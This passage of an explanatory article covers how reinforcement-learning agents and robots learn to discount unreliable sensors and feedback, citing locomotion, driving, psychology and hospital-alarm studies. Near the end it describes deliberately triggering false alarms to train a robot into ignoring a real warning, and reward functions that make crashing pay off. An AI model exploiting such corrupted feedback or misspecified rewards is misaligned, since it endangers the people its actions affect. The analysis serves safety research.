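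Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on two stores of its own, one of states that came shortly before a catastrophe and one of safe states, drawing half its examples from each. Catastrophes are rare enough that the first store can keep them all. The agent then subtracts a penalty from the target of each Q-learning update:

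target = reward + best estimate in the next state − fear factor × predicted probability of catastrophe

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Agents with fear also did far better in Cart-Pole and scored higher in all three Atari games tested. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed, while the one with fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, however, the agent with fear scored higher but lost lives about as often as the ordinary DQN, so a higher score did not always mean greater safety. Replaying catastrophes more often, a more obvious fix, did not help.

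The second network is a learned alarm, and it could be useless for the same reason as a bad drop sensor. In some Cart-Pole runs, it predicted danger only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In runs that went well, the fear network tended to give earlier, milder warnings. The penalty can also lower the average reward. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, this loss is at most the fear factor times the share of time that the best policy spends near danger. With the fear factor of 40 that they used in Adventure Seeker, that guarantee is informative only if the best policy is near danger less than one-fortieth of the time.

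More recent agents built on language models can keep such lessons outside the network. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), a language model wrote down rules about what had proved dangerous and read them before each new attempt. The model's weights never changed, so further training could not overwrite the rules. But the model replaced the old text after each new round of experience, so rules could still be lost in a bad rewrite.

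### What animals learn about useless cues

Psychologists had a version of the robot's update rule before computer scientists did, and reinforcement learning took some of its ideas from them. The Rescorla–Wagner model, from 1972, describes how an animal comes to expect an outcome, such as food or a shock, after a cue, such as a tone. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, give it as:

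change in V = α × β × (λ − sum of V over all cues present)

V is how strongly the animal associates the cue with the outcome. λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome. With a single cue, this rule is the same as the robot's simplified rule, with α × β as the step size.

When there are several cues, they compete because the agent adds their predictions together. If the robot's camera already predicts every drop, the drop sensor adds nothing to the prediction, and the robot learns nothing about it. Psychologists call this *blocking*. A learner can therefore ignore a perfectly reliable alarm because it has already learned to predict the same event from another cue. Blocking may be less dependable than textbooks suggest, though. Sosa and Treviño discuss a series of 15 failed attempts to reproduce it in rats and mice,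 which critics have attributed partly to the choice of cues.

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a cue's α never changes. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that it does, because animals learn which cues are worth attending to. As Eatherington and Haselgrove (2022), in *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness*, set out his theory, attention to a cue rises if it predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and falls if it does no better than they do. Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, argued for something close to the reverse, that a cue loses its capacity for new learning once the animal can accurately predict what follows it. In their model, attention on each trial equals the size of the surprise on the previous one:

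α on this trial = |λ − sum of V| on the previous trial

The two theories make different predictions about an alarm that is right half the time. Mackintosh's theory predicts that the animal will pay less and less attention to the alarm if other cues do better. Pearce and Hall's predicts that attention will stay high because every outcome is a surprise. For the drop sensor, both theories predict that attention will fade over a long run of false alarms, but they differ on what happens after a true one. Pearce and Hall's α jumps back up immediately because the fall is so surprising. Mackintosh's doesn't, because the alarm has so far predicted the fall no better than anything else has. *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* suggests that the two theories may describe separate processes, and other researchers have built hybrid models that include both.

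Knowing that a cue is informative may not be enough to make a learner attend to it. Eatherington and Haselgrove tracked people's eyes while they looked for a target letter among three. One of the other letters always appeared with the same target, and the other did not predict the target. People learned which letters went together, but they did not look at the informative letter for longer than the uninformative one. They began to favour it only when it came before the target and they had to use it to choose a response. People might likewise stop attending to an alarm that never affects what they do, even if it is informative.

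### Why a useless cue is slow to regain influence

Sosa and Treviño give the example of a squirrel that has heard wind in the leaves many times with nothing following. If a bird of prey later makes the same sound as it approaches, the squirrel will probably be slow to learn that the sound now signals danger. This is *latent inhibition*, slower learning about a cue that the animal has often met with no outcome following. *Latent Inhibition in Schizophrenia and Schizotypy* describes a similar effect, *learned irrelevance*, in which the cue and the outcome have both occurred but were unrelated. A robot that hears a hundred alarms and meets no stairs is in the squirrel's position. If it also met plenty of stairs, but no more often after an alarm than after silence, it would be learning that the alarm is irrelevant.

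In both cases the animal has lost an expectation and also become slower to form a new one. Suppose a learner expects nothing after an alarm, and a technician then repairs the sensor so that every alarm is true. With a step size of 0.1, the learner's estimate that an alarm means a drop passes 50% after 7 true alarms. If years of false alarms have cut its attention to a tenth, so that the step size is 0.01, the estimate passes 50% only after 69.

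The simple Q-learner does not have this problem. Its step size for the alarm is the same after a thousand false alarms as after none, and one fall with a penalty of 1,000 is enough to make it stop. A neural network is more like the squirrel, even without a separate setting for attention. If training has shrunk the weights that carry the alarm into the network, the alarm barely affects the output, and the later weights that depend on it receive only tiny corrections. The network can recover, but it may need many more true alarms than it needed to learn about the sensor at first.

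### Doubting the feedback instead of the sensor

All of this assumes that the robot's rewards are accurate. In practice, the program that scores the robot also relies on some instrument, perhaps a tilt detector that registers falls, and that can be wrong too. The robot can handle an unreliable drop sensor by giving its alarms little weight when choosing an action, but handling unreliable feedback means giving outcomes little weight when learning from them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) examined the problem of learning from false rewards. It compared several ways of teaching an agent what its designers want and judged some safer than others because of how their feedback was arranged.

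*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that gets no direct information about which feedback is reliable. Its framework, Monitor-Trust-Regulator, has three parts. A monitor tracks signs of how the agent's learning is going, such as whether its policy or preferred action keeps changing. A trust estimator turns those signs into a weight between 0 and 1 for each experience. A regulator multiplies the learning update by that weight, so the agent learns less from experiences with lower weights.

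In the tests, trust fell while the rewards were systematically misleading, levelled off well above zero, and rose again when the rewards became accurate. When the rewards were only noisy, trust stayed moderate to high. The practical benefit varied. With 30% of rewards corrupted on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average score rose only from 805 to 854, well within the spread between runs. The worst result improved more, from 383 to 634. When the corruption affected only certain states, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914.

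Zhang and colleagues also trained an image classifier on labels that were partly wrong for the first 30% of training and correct after that. Its accuracy recovered to about 98%, but it had become very confident during the early period and stayed that way. They take this as a sign that the early errors had left lasting damage inside the network. Confidence alone is weak evidence for that, because a network trained only on correct labels would also be confident at 98% accuracy.

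Distrusting feedback could also make the delivery robot ignore its alarm. If it gave a reported fall a trust weight of 0.1, the estimate for driving on would drop to −10 instead of −100, and 22 fully trusted safe passes would restore it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single false experience can look just like a rare true one. If the robot has driven on safely a hundred times, a report of a genuine fall will look like a mistake.

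### Experiments with unreliable warnings

A direct test would be to train an agent with a reliable alarm that sounds before a hazard, gradually make the alarm less reliable, and record how the agent's response changes. No one seems to have published such an experiment with a reinforcement learning agent, so the account above relies on the mathematics of the update rules and on experiments that each cover part of the problem.

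*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) tested how distrust affects an agent's behavior. The experimenters told some artificial agents to trust a source and others to distrust it, then gave them all the same false statement from that source. The statement led to roughly nine hundred futile actions over a simulated week in each run with trusting agents, and none in the runs with distrusting agents. But the experimenters had assigned the level of trust, so the agents did not have to learn it.

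Gallego's experiment comes closer, because his agents had to distinguish reliable warnings from unreliable ones. The agents were language models playing small grid games, each with a hidden danger. A warning followed each dangerous action, and in some runs the experimenter added false warnings after up to half of the safe actions. The agents were told that warnings might be noisy, but not how noisy. Because these warnings came after the action, they were feedback rather than an advance alarm like the drop sensor's.

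When half of the safe actions drew false warnings, the agent's hidden safety score fell by only 15% on average. In three of the five games, the score was about as good as with clean warnings, but in the other two it fell to 35 and 17, which are exactly the scores for taking the unsafe route. In those two games, the false warnings had apparently removed the benefit of the true ones.

In one game, a racing track, the agent did very badly when 5% of safe actions drew a false warning, but recovered when false warnings were more frequent. Gallego suggests that the agent overreacted to each false warning when there were few, but looked for patterns when there were many. One rule it wrote counted an action as dangerous only if the same action in the same place had drawn a warning in at least two episodes. Each setting was run only three times, so some of these differences could be due to chance.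 Even with no false warnings, the agent's scores in the game with the largest drop ranged from 17 to 41.

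## How do neural-network controllers learn when to trust a sensor?

The drop sensor's false alarm rate of 5% is an average over the whole building. Suppose half of the robot's approaches are on polished floor, where the rate is 9.9%, and half are on carpet, where it is 0.1%. Suppose also that drops are equally common on both. An alarm on polished floor then has a 1% chance of being true, while an alarm on carpet has a 49% chance. If the penalty for a fall is 30, a robot that has to treat all alarms alike does best to ignore them, and loses 3,000 over 100,000 approaches. A robot that stops only at alarms on carpet loses about 1,670.

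A robot that treats all alarms alike gives the sensor a *fixed low weight*. *Conditional trust* means giving the sensor more or less weight depending on whether it seems reliable at the moment.

The robot may not be able to tell what floor it is on, but its recent readings contain clues. Suppose it has made 20 safe approaches on one floor, which was equally likely to be carpet or polished. If the alarm stayed silent throughout, the floor is probably carpet, and a new alarm has a 7.3% chance of being true. The robot should stop, because that is above the stopping threshold of 3.3%. If there was one false alarm among the 20, the floor is probably polished. A new alarm then has only a 1.0% chance of being true, and the robot should drive on. The new alarm sounds the same in both cases, so the robot can choose correctly only if it remembers the earlier approaches.

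### Inferring reliability from memory

A network without memory can learn when to trust a sensor only if the fault is visible in the current input, as when a camera image goes black. A recurrent network can also use evidence from earlier readings, which it carries in its hidden state.

There is good evidence that training can produce this kind of inference. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks, such as predicting the tosses of a biased coin, and four tasks of choosing between two slot machines. Each run lasted 20 steps and had new hidden settings, such as how often each machine paid out. This kind of training is called *meta-learning* because the network learns how to learn about each new run. The researchers chose tasks simple enough that they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian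 agent would do. After training, the networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agent's, and the networks earned about the same reward as the ideal agent in the slot machine tasks.

In one task, a machine's payout rate was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the same assumption the delivery robot made when it counted true and false alarms. An ideal agent needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine. To find out whether the trained networks stored something equivalent, Mikulik and colleagues trained another network to translate between their memories and the ideal agent's. Translating a trained network's memory into the ideal agent's worked well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained networks also stored irrelevant details, such as the order in which heads and tails came up.

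If engineers trained the delivery robot in thousands of simulated buildings with different floors and sensors, it might learn to do something like the 20-approach calculation in its hidden state without being programmed to. But Mikulik and colleagues note that their result holds only if training converges on the best policy and the network can represent it. Neither condition is guaranteed in harder tasks.

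### A walking robot with an unreliable map

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. ANYmal can feel the ground through its legs, but only after a foot has landed. It can also map the height of the ground ahead using depth cameras or lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The map is often wrong. Deep snow and tall grass look solid, an overhanging branch looks like a tall obstacle, and a shiny metal floor once appeared as a trench. When the robot's feet slip, it misjudges its own position and the map shifts.

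Many earlier controllers avoided these problems outdoors by not using vision, which amounts to giving it a fixed weight of zero, but this made them slow. In the researchers' tests, an earlier controller without vision walked at 0.6 metres per second and began to fail at steps 20 cm high. The new controller walked at 1.2 metres per second and reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm.

Training took place in simulation, in two stages. First, a "teacher" network learned to walk by reinforcement learning, with perfect information about the terrain. Then a "student" network learned to imitate the teacher's actions using only the information the real robot would have, including a faulty map. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain from its internal belief. Because the teacher's map was always correct, only the student had to learn how far to trust the map, and it learned this by imitation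 rather than from rewards and penalties.

The student practised with three kinds of map. In 60% of cases the map had ordinary noise, and in 30% it had large offsets, as if the robot had misjudged its position or the ground were soft. In the remaining 10%, the noise was so heavy that the map was useless. The kind of map could also change partway through a run, so the student had to keep checking the map.

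The student's *belief encoder* combines the map with what the robot feels. Simplified, it works like this:

summary = recurrent network (leg and body sensors, map features, memory)

gate = σ(g(summary))

belief = f(summary) + gate × map features

Here f and g are small networks, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each of the 96 map features has its own gate value. If the value is close to 1, the feature passes almost unchanged into the belief. If it is close to 0, the feature has less influence, because it can still reach the belief, but only through the summary.

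The researchers tested the controller on obstacles that the map would misrepresent, and displayed the robot's estimate of the terrain with the network that had reconstructed terrain during training. The robot prepared to step onto a foam block that looked solid, but when its foot sank, its estimate of the block's height quickly fell and stayed low after the foot lifted off. When the obstacle was a block of clear plastic, the robot walked as if the floor were flat until it hit the block, then raised its estimate and stepped up. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, inferred that there was a step and climbed it. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

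The robot never fell in any of its outdoor trials, which included a 2.2 km mountain hike. It finished the hike in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes that a hiking guide suggests for people.

Miki and colleagues also trained versions without the gate or without recurrence. Recurrence improved the results with and without the gate, and networks without recurrence failed to reconstruct the hidden information about the terrain. The gate brought the student's actions closer to the teacher's on all ten types of terrain when the map was good, and on nine of the ten when it was bad. The researchers conclude that the gate mainly helps the controller use the map when the map is reliable, but on three types of terrain the gate helped more when the map was bad.

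The delivery robot could step off a narrow cliff edge with this controller. The sensors can't see the ground beyond the edge, and Miki and colleagues warn that the controller may act as if the surface continues. It has no separate measure of its uncertainty that would make it slow down or probe with a foot. Relying on touch works well when the robot misjudges a stair and bumps into it, but by the time the robot detects a drop by touch, it may already be falling.

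*Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) applied the same kind of encoder to two-legged robots.

### Learning from collisions

*Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to train a different part of ANYmal's software, the policy that steers it towards a target. During training, the robot's map showed safe ground in place of half the obstacles and pits. The policy had a recurrent memory and could sense forces on the robot's body and legs. It learned to back up and sidestep after hitting an unmapped obstacle, and to pull the robot out after stepping into an unmapped pit.

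A teacher with perfect information would have been little help here, because it would walk around every obstacle and never demonstrate what to do after a collision.

In simulation, the policy reached its target more than 80% of the time even when every obstacle or pit was invisible. A conventional planner succeeded every time with a perfect map, but did much worse as the map omitted more obstacles. A policy trained with every obstacle visible also did much worse as obstacles disappeared, which suggests that a policy has to experience faults in training to learn how to respond to them.

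The map's only fault in this experiment was leaving out real obstacles. It never showed false ones, so the policy could learn to rely less on a clear map but had no false alarms to learn from. Its success therefore doesn't show that the same training would produce a sensible response to false alarms.

### What training with faults can cost

Training with faulty sensors can make a policy worse when the sensors work. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, measured this with a simulated robot in a 10-metre-square maze, where its lidar readings became very noisy or its camera went black in some areas. They trained the policies with four reinforcement learning algorithms. TD3 and PPO are standard methods without memory, PPO-LSTM adds a recurrent memory to PPO, and DreamerV3 learns a recurrent model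 of its surroundings.

The table shows how often each policy reached the goal when the sensors worked everywhere. The faulty areas in training were 3 metres square.

| Algorithm and sensor | Trained without faults | Trained with faults |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, lidar | 87.2% | 69.6% |
| PPO, lidar | 83.0% | 68.0% |
| DreamerV3, camera | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| TD3, camera | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| PPO-LSTM, camera | 82.2% | 72.4% |
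| PPO, camera | 71.6% | 71.0% |

A policy that had learned exactly when to trust its sensors would lose very little performance when they work, because it would soon recognise that they were working. A large loss suggests that the policy has learned a compromise between handling working sensors and handling faulty ones, although it may also have learned less about normal driving because it had less practice with good data.

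Training with noise helped PPO with lidar when the noise was widespread. With a noisy area 7 metres square, its success rate rose from 35% to 54%. TD3 with lidar did best when it had trained without noise.

The robots' paths show that PPO improved by learning to keep going blindly through the noise instead of stopping. Over 100 runs with the large noisy area, the policy trained without noise reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times, often after stopping in the noise. The policy trained with noise reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times.

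That was a sensible response to the rewards. Crashing and standing still until time ran out each lost 1 point. From the start of a run, stopping for good was therefore as bad as crashing, which puts the stopping threshold at 100%. The other policy had not learned to be careful either. Wisniewski and colleagues think it stopped because the noisy readings were unlike anything in its training.

Having a recurrent memory did not guarantee better results. In the test on faulty areas of the same size, PPO-LSTM was the only algorithm that did not benefit from training with camera faults. DreamerV3, which also has a recurrent memory, did best in that test, reaching the goal 81% of the time.

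### Telling an agent when its perception is faulty

An agent that can't work out when a sensor is faulty might do better if another system told it. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents trained by reinforcement learning to drive 150 metres along a straight road in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agents controlled only the accelerator and brake. They saw the road from above, and the researchers sometimes deleted other vehicles from the view.

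An agent that had always seen every vehicle in training drove into the car in front whenever that car was invisible. A second agent trained with missing vehicles but got no indication of when they were missing. It always drove more slowly and left a larger gap, and it finished only about 70% of its runs even when every vehicle was visible. This is much like giving the sensor a fixed low weight, because the agent gave little credence to a road that looked clear in case a vehicle was missing.

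A third agent received a code that identified which vehicles, if any, were missing. It braked less than the second agent in every test and tended to follow more closely. After some delay, it also closed the gap when the code indicated that it could see the car in front and dropped back when it could not.

Even so, the third agent finished only a third of its runs when the faults kept changing. Its code was also always correct, which no real fault detector can match. The comparison may exaggerate the need for a fault detector, because the agents chose actions from the current observation alone. An agent with memory might have noticed that a car had vanished between observations.

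### Weighing a camera against a lidar

A newer driving system estimates for itself how damaged its sensor data is. Tao, Jin and colleagues trained it to imitate a simulator's autopilot (*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, August 2026). During training, a program added eight kinds of camera fault, such as mud and glare, and five kinds of lidar fault, and recorded which parts of each image or scan it had damaged and how badly. The network learned to estimate this damage from the sensor data alone.

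The system uses these estimates in two ways. Within each sensor's data, it multiplies the features from each small area by a local weight:

local weight = exp(−gain × estimated damage)

A patch of mud then reduces the influence of the part of the image it covers but barely affects the rest. The system also divides its overall trust between the camera and the lidar, in shares that add up to 1. Neither share can fall below 0.15, because a badly damaged sensor may still pick up something useful, such as a traffic light.

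If one sensor is usually more helpful, training could push nearly all the trust towards it, even when both are working. To prevent this, Tao and colleagues added a penalty during training:

penalty = (camera's share of trust − ½)²

The penalty applies only to undamaged data, so it keeps the shares about equal in normal conditions but still lets them shift when there is a fault.

Dividing trust between two sensors is not enough if both are broken, because the shares still add up to 1. The system therefore has a separate alarm that estimates how large the error in its planned path might be. The estimate accounts for the worst damage to each sensor, and a safety controller could use it to slow or stop the car.

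The researchers tested the system on 36 simulated routes, with faults that lasted the whole route. The driving score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. TransFuser is an earlier system that combines camera and lidar features without estimating whether they are damaged.

| Damaged sensor | Equal fixed weights | TransFuser | New system |
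|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The gains over TransFuser are substantial, but the damage estimates have weaknesses. They rise more steeply for the lidar than for the camera, so as both sensors got worse together, the system gave the camera more and more weight even though the camera was failing too. A shift in the camera's colours barely changed its damage estimate, though this was the mildest fault in the test.

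The damage estimates also come from the current frame, with no record of how reliable the sensor has been. That can work for mud or glare, which are visible in the image. It would work less well for something like ANYmal's foam block, which looked like solid ground until the robot stepped on it.

### Relying on a sensor that doesn't matter

A sensor can also have too much influence even when it works properly. In *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (2026), Yang, Romeres and colleagues studied robot policies built on large vision-language models and trained to imitate demonstrations. One of their robots had a camera on its head and one on each wrist. While it drove across a room, the wrist cameras showed only the floor. Placing unfamiliar objects in view of the wrist cameras could make the robot stall, even though the head camera's view was unchanged. The policy had apparently learned to associate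 the usual look of the floor with being on the right path.

In simulated navigation tasks, the policy succeeded 42% of the time with all its cameras working. Blocking large parts of the irrelevant wrist views reduced this to 15%.

A common remedy is *sensor dropout*, which hides randomly chosen sensors during training so that the policy doesn't depend too heavily on any one. Here, the success rate with blocked wrist cameras was 15% with or without it. Yang and colleagues point out that random dropout treats every sensor and every moment alike, so it doesn't teach the policy which sensor matters when.

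Their alternative scores each camera at each moment by how much of its view task-relevant objects fill. When a camera scores low, training penalises the policy for changing its action if that camera's image is corrupted. When a camera scores high, training penalises the policy for acting differently if it has only that camera's image. This raised the success rate with blocked wrist cameras to 37% and left the rate with all cameras working at about 41%. On a real two-armed robot with unfamiliar objects in view, success rose from 30% to 85% over 40 trials.

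The scores depend on people specifying in advance which objects matter. They also measure relevance, not reliability, so a camera with a clear but misleading view of the right object would still get a high score.

### Faults that training left out

Most of these systems faced tests that resembled their training.

| Study | How the policy learned | Faults in training | Faults in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
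| Miki and colleagues | Reinforcement for the teacher, imitation for the student | Map noise and offsets | Foam, clear plastic, snow and covered sensors on a real robot |
| Jin and colleagues | Reinforcement | Half of obstacles and pits invisible | None, half or all invisible |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Reinforcement | Areas with lidar noise or no camera | The same faults over smaller or larger areas |
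| Grabowsky and colleagues | Reinforcement | Missing vehicles | Missing vehicles |
| Tao and colleagues | Imitation | 13 camera and lidar faults | The same faults, some more severe, and simple masks |
| Yang and colleagues | Imitation | Randomly erased patches | Blacked-out patches and unfamiliar objects |

ANYmal's designers had anticipated much of what the robot met in its tests, even though those tests look the most varied. They included large offsets in training partly to represent soft ground. When the covered sensors left the map empty, the software filled it with random values, much like the useless maps the student had practised with. The robot's success with covered sensors is therefore not evidence that it could recognise an entirely new kind of fault. Tao and colleagues likewise say that their tests don't establish that their system can detect unfamiliar conditions in general.

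Better inference would not solve this by itself. Suppose the delivery robot has trained only on carpet and polished floor, and has learned to do the 20-approach calculation perfectly. It then enters a building where the floors don't set off the alarm but a loose wire occasionally does. After one false alarm, the robot concludes that it is probably on polished floor and gives the next alarm a 1.0% chance of being true. It cannot conclude that the fault is new, because its training never included that possibility. The next section explains how such mistakes lead to accidents.

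*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that agents that have learned to act like ideal Bayesians behave in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. It proposes changes to meta-learning that make agents act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge, and reports that these changes work in basic decision-making experiments.

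## When does learned discounting become dangerous?

A robot that has learned to ignore its drop sensor relies on several assumptions, which may be unstated. Future alarms must be about as reliable as those in training, and the reward must count a fall as heavily as people do. Alarms that the robot treats alike must really be alike. Its other sensors must still work near a drop, and nobody must be setting off false alarms on purpose. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the robot's learned behavior can take it off a staircase.

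### A repaired sensor

With a penalty of 30 for a fall, the robot correctly learns to ignore the alarm. Now a technician fits a better sensor, with the same hit rate of 95% but a false alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 5%. The posterior becomes:

(0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.49

Nearly half of all alarms are now true, up from 1.9%. Driving on after an alarm loses 14.6 on average, compared with 1 for stopping, but a robot with a frozen policy still drives on.

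After the repair, this robot still falls 100 times in 100,000 approaches, for a loss of 3,000. If it responded to the new alarm, it would fall five times and lose about 345. The danger is that people will see a working sensor, assume that the robot uses it, and send the robot to work near steeper stairs.

Moving the robot to another building can do more direct harm. Suppose it keeps the old sensor, but there is now a drop ahead on 1 approach in 100. The sensor's error rates are the same, but 16% of its alarms are now true, so this is also a reliability shift. Driving on after an alarm now loses 4.8 on average, and the robot with the frozen policy falls 1,000 times in 100,000 approaches.

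A robot that keeps learning will adjust eventually, but long experience can slow it down. The robot that estimates the posterior by counting, for example, gives old alarms the same weight as new ones. Suppose it has heard 1,000 alarms, 19 of them true, and its estimate is 2.0%. After the repair, half the alarms are true, but the robot has to fall about 15 more times before its estimate passes the stopping threshold of 3.3%. A robot that had heard only 100 alarms, two of them true, would need to fall once.

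Small changes to sensors can disrupt a trained policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) tested policies trained to control a simulated system using eight sensors in fixed positions. Moving the sensors slightly at random typically made the policies perform poorly, although training across many sensor layouts helped. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) lists changes in camera calibration, lighting and sensor noise among those that can invalidate what a policy has learned.

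Tests of how well an agent adapts can also miss the harm it does while adapting. In *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026), the researchers made a robot's turning less effective partway through an experiment, without any signal of the change. The first policy the robot used afterwards still reflected the old conditions. The researchers measured performance during the adjustment as well as at the end, because a good final result can hide earlier harmful behaviour. For example, the counting robot would pass a final test even though it had fallen 15 times before then.

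### A penalty that is too low

The designers set the penalty for a fall at 30, but suppose the harm to people is really 1,000, perhaps because someone may be standing on the stairs. The table shows each policy's losses over 100,000 approaches with the original sensor.

| Policy | Loss counted by the reward | Loss to people |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Heed the alarm | 5,240 | 10,090 |

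Ignoring the alarm earns more reward on average than responding to it, but is far worse for people. More training can't fix this because it only fits the policy more closely to the reward. An engineer who compared the two policies by average reward would also pick the wrong one.

A wrong penalty can go unnoticed when the sensor is good. With the repaired sensor, the robot should stop at an alarm whether the penalty for a fall is 30 or 1,000, so a robot trained from scratch with that sensor would behave well even with the wrong penalty. The choice of penalty changes whether the robot should stop only when the posterior is between the two stopping thresholds, 0.1% and 3.3%. It therefore matters most for doubtful alarms, which are the ones an agent learns to discount.

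Badly set penalties seem to be common in research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published papers. For nine of these functions, they could calculate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for one that stays safely parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total.

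They then worked out how much risk each reward function accepts. If p is the probability of arriving safely, an agent is indifferent between driving and staying parked when:

value of staying parked = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing

The probability of a crash at that point, 1 − p, corresponds to the robot's stopping threshold. Knox and colleagues converted it into kilometres driven per collision and compared it with rough estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and all came from research papers rather than cars on sale.

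One argument for low penalties is that an agent that loses a great deal from every crash while it is still a bad driver may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. But all eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the agent's driving satisfied them. A penalty chosen this way may reflect what made training work more than how bad a crash is. Designers can't look up the right number either, because according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no existing standard defines safety in a way that they could apply to a reward function.

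### Averages that hide an exception

A sensor with a poor record overall can be very reliable in one rare situation. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 of its 100,000 approaches at a loading bay, and on ten of them the floor ends at an open door. The drop sensor sounds on all ten and on none of the other 90. Elsewhere it sounds 5,080 times, and only 85 of those alarms, or 1.7%, are true.

A robot that can't tell the bay from a corridor has to treat all alarms alike, so it ignores them and falls ten times, losing 300. If it could recognise the bay, it would stop there at every alarm and lose only 10. Training puts only weak pressure on it to learn the difference, because doing so would lower its total loss only from 3,000 to 2,710, and an alarm in the bay comes up just once in 10,000 approaches.

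Hospital monitors show how large such differences can be. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. Four nurse scientists judged whether each of 12,671 heart rhythm alarms was true.

| Alarm | Number judged | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32.3% |
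| Asystole | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 96.7% |
| All six | 12,671 | 88.8% |

The most reliable of the six types of alarm were those for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and asystole, in which it stops. The most frequent alarm, for accelerated ventricular rhythm, was nearly always false, and treatment guidelines call for no action even when it is true. Someone who relied on the overall rate would give a ventricular fibrillation alarm an 11% chance of being true, but 68% of those alarms were true. The overall rate also partly reflects a single patient with a weak heart signal, who produced 45% of all the alarms judged.

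A nurse standing at the monitor can see which alarm is sounding, but a nurse away from the bedside may not be able to tell. At the children's hospital that Bonafide, Lin and colleagues studied in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), the text message sent to a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

### Sensors that fail together

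The robot may ignore its drop sensor because it has a better one, such as a camera that misses only 1 drop in 100 and almost never mistakes safe floor for a drop. If the alarm sounds but the camera shows solid floor, a robot that treats the two sensors' errors as unrelated divides the odds of a drop by 100, from 19:999 to about 1 in 5,000. Driving on then looks safe even if the penalty for a fall is 1,000.

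Now suppose workers have switched off the lights in a corridor and taken up some floor panels. In the dark, the camera reports solid floor whether or not there is a hole, so its report is useless. Holes are also much more common here, say on 1 approach in 20. The drop sensor's alarm multiplies the odds of a drop by 19, from 1:19 to 1:1, which is a 50% chance. The camera's 1% miss rate may have been accurate as an average, but most of its misses could come from places like this one. The building work makes the alarm more likely to be true and also disables the camera, which the robot relies on more.

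Drew and colleagues describe a related mistake that produces a false alarm. Six of a patient's seven heart traces showed a dangerous rhythm, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The seventh didn't use the right-arm electrode, and the patient was probably moving that arm, perhaps brushing their teeth. The movement also distorted the breathing signal, which gave a rate of 162 breaths a minute. A system that treated each trace as independent evidence would have put the probability of an emergency close to 100%, even though one arm movement explained all the alarming readings.

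### False alarms on purpose

If a robot is still learning, someone may be able to make it ignore an alarm just by setting the alarm off repeatedly when there is no danger. With a penalty of 30, the robot that counts its alarms starts driving on after 29 false alarms in a row. Each update is correct if these alarms are a fair sample of future ones, but here someone has chosen them to mislead the robot.

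Interference can't change a frozen policy once the robot is at work, although it could affect the policy during training. But a frozen policy also keeps discounting a sensor after a technician repairs it, so designers can't avoid both dangers just by deciding whether the robot keeps learning.

False alarms can also come from people with good intentions. The US National Weather Service sometimes broadcasts test warnings nationwide. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested a weather assistant built on a language model and found that its software didn't filter out these tests. All ten tsunami warnings in an early version of the test data were drills, and the assistant could have presented one to a user as real.

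### A one-second delay in Tempe

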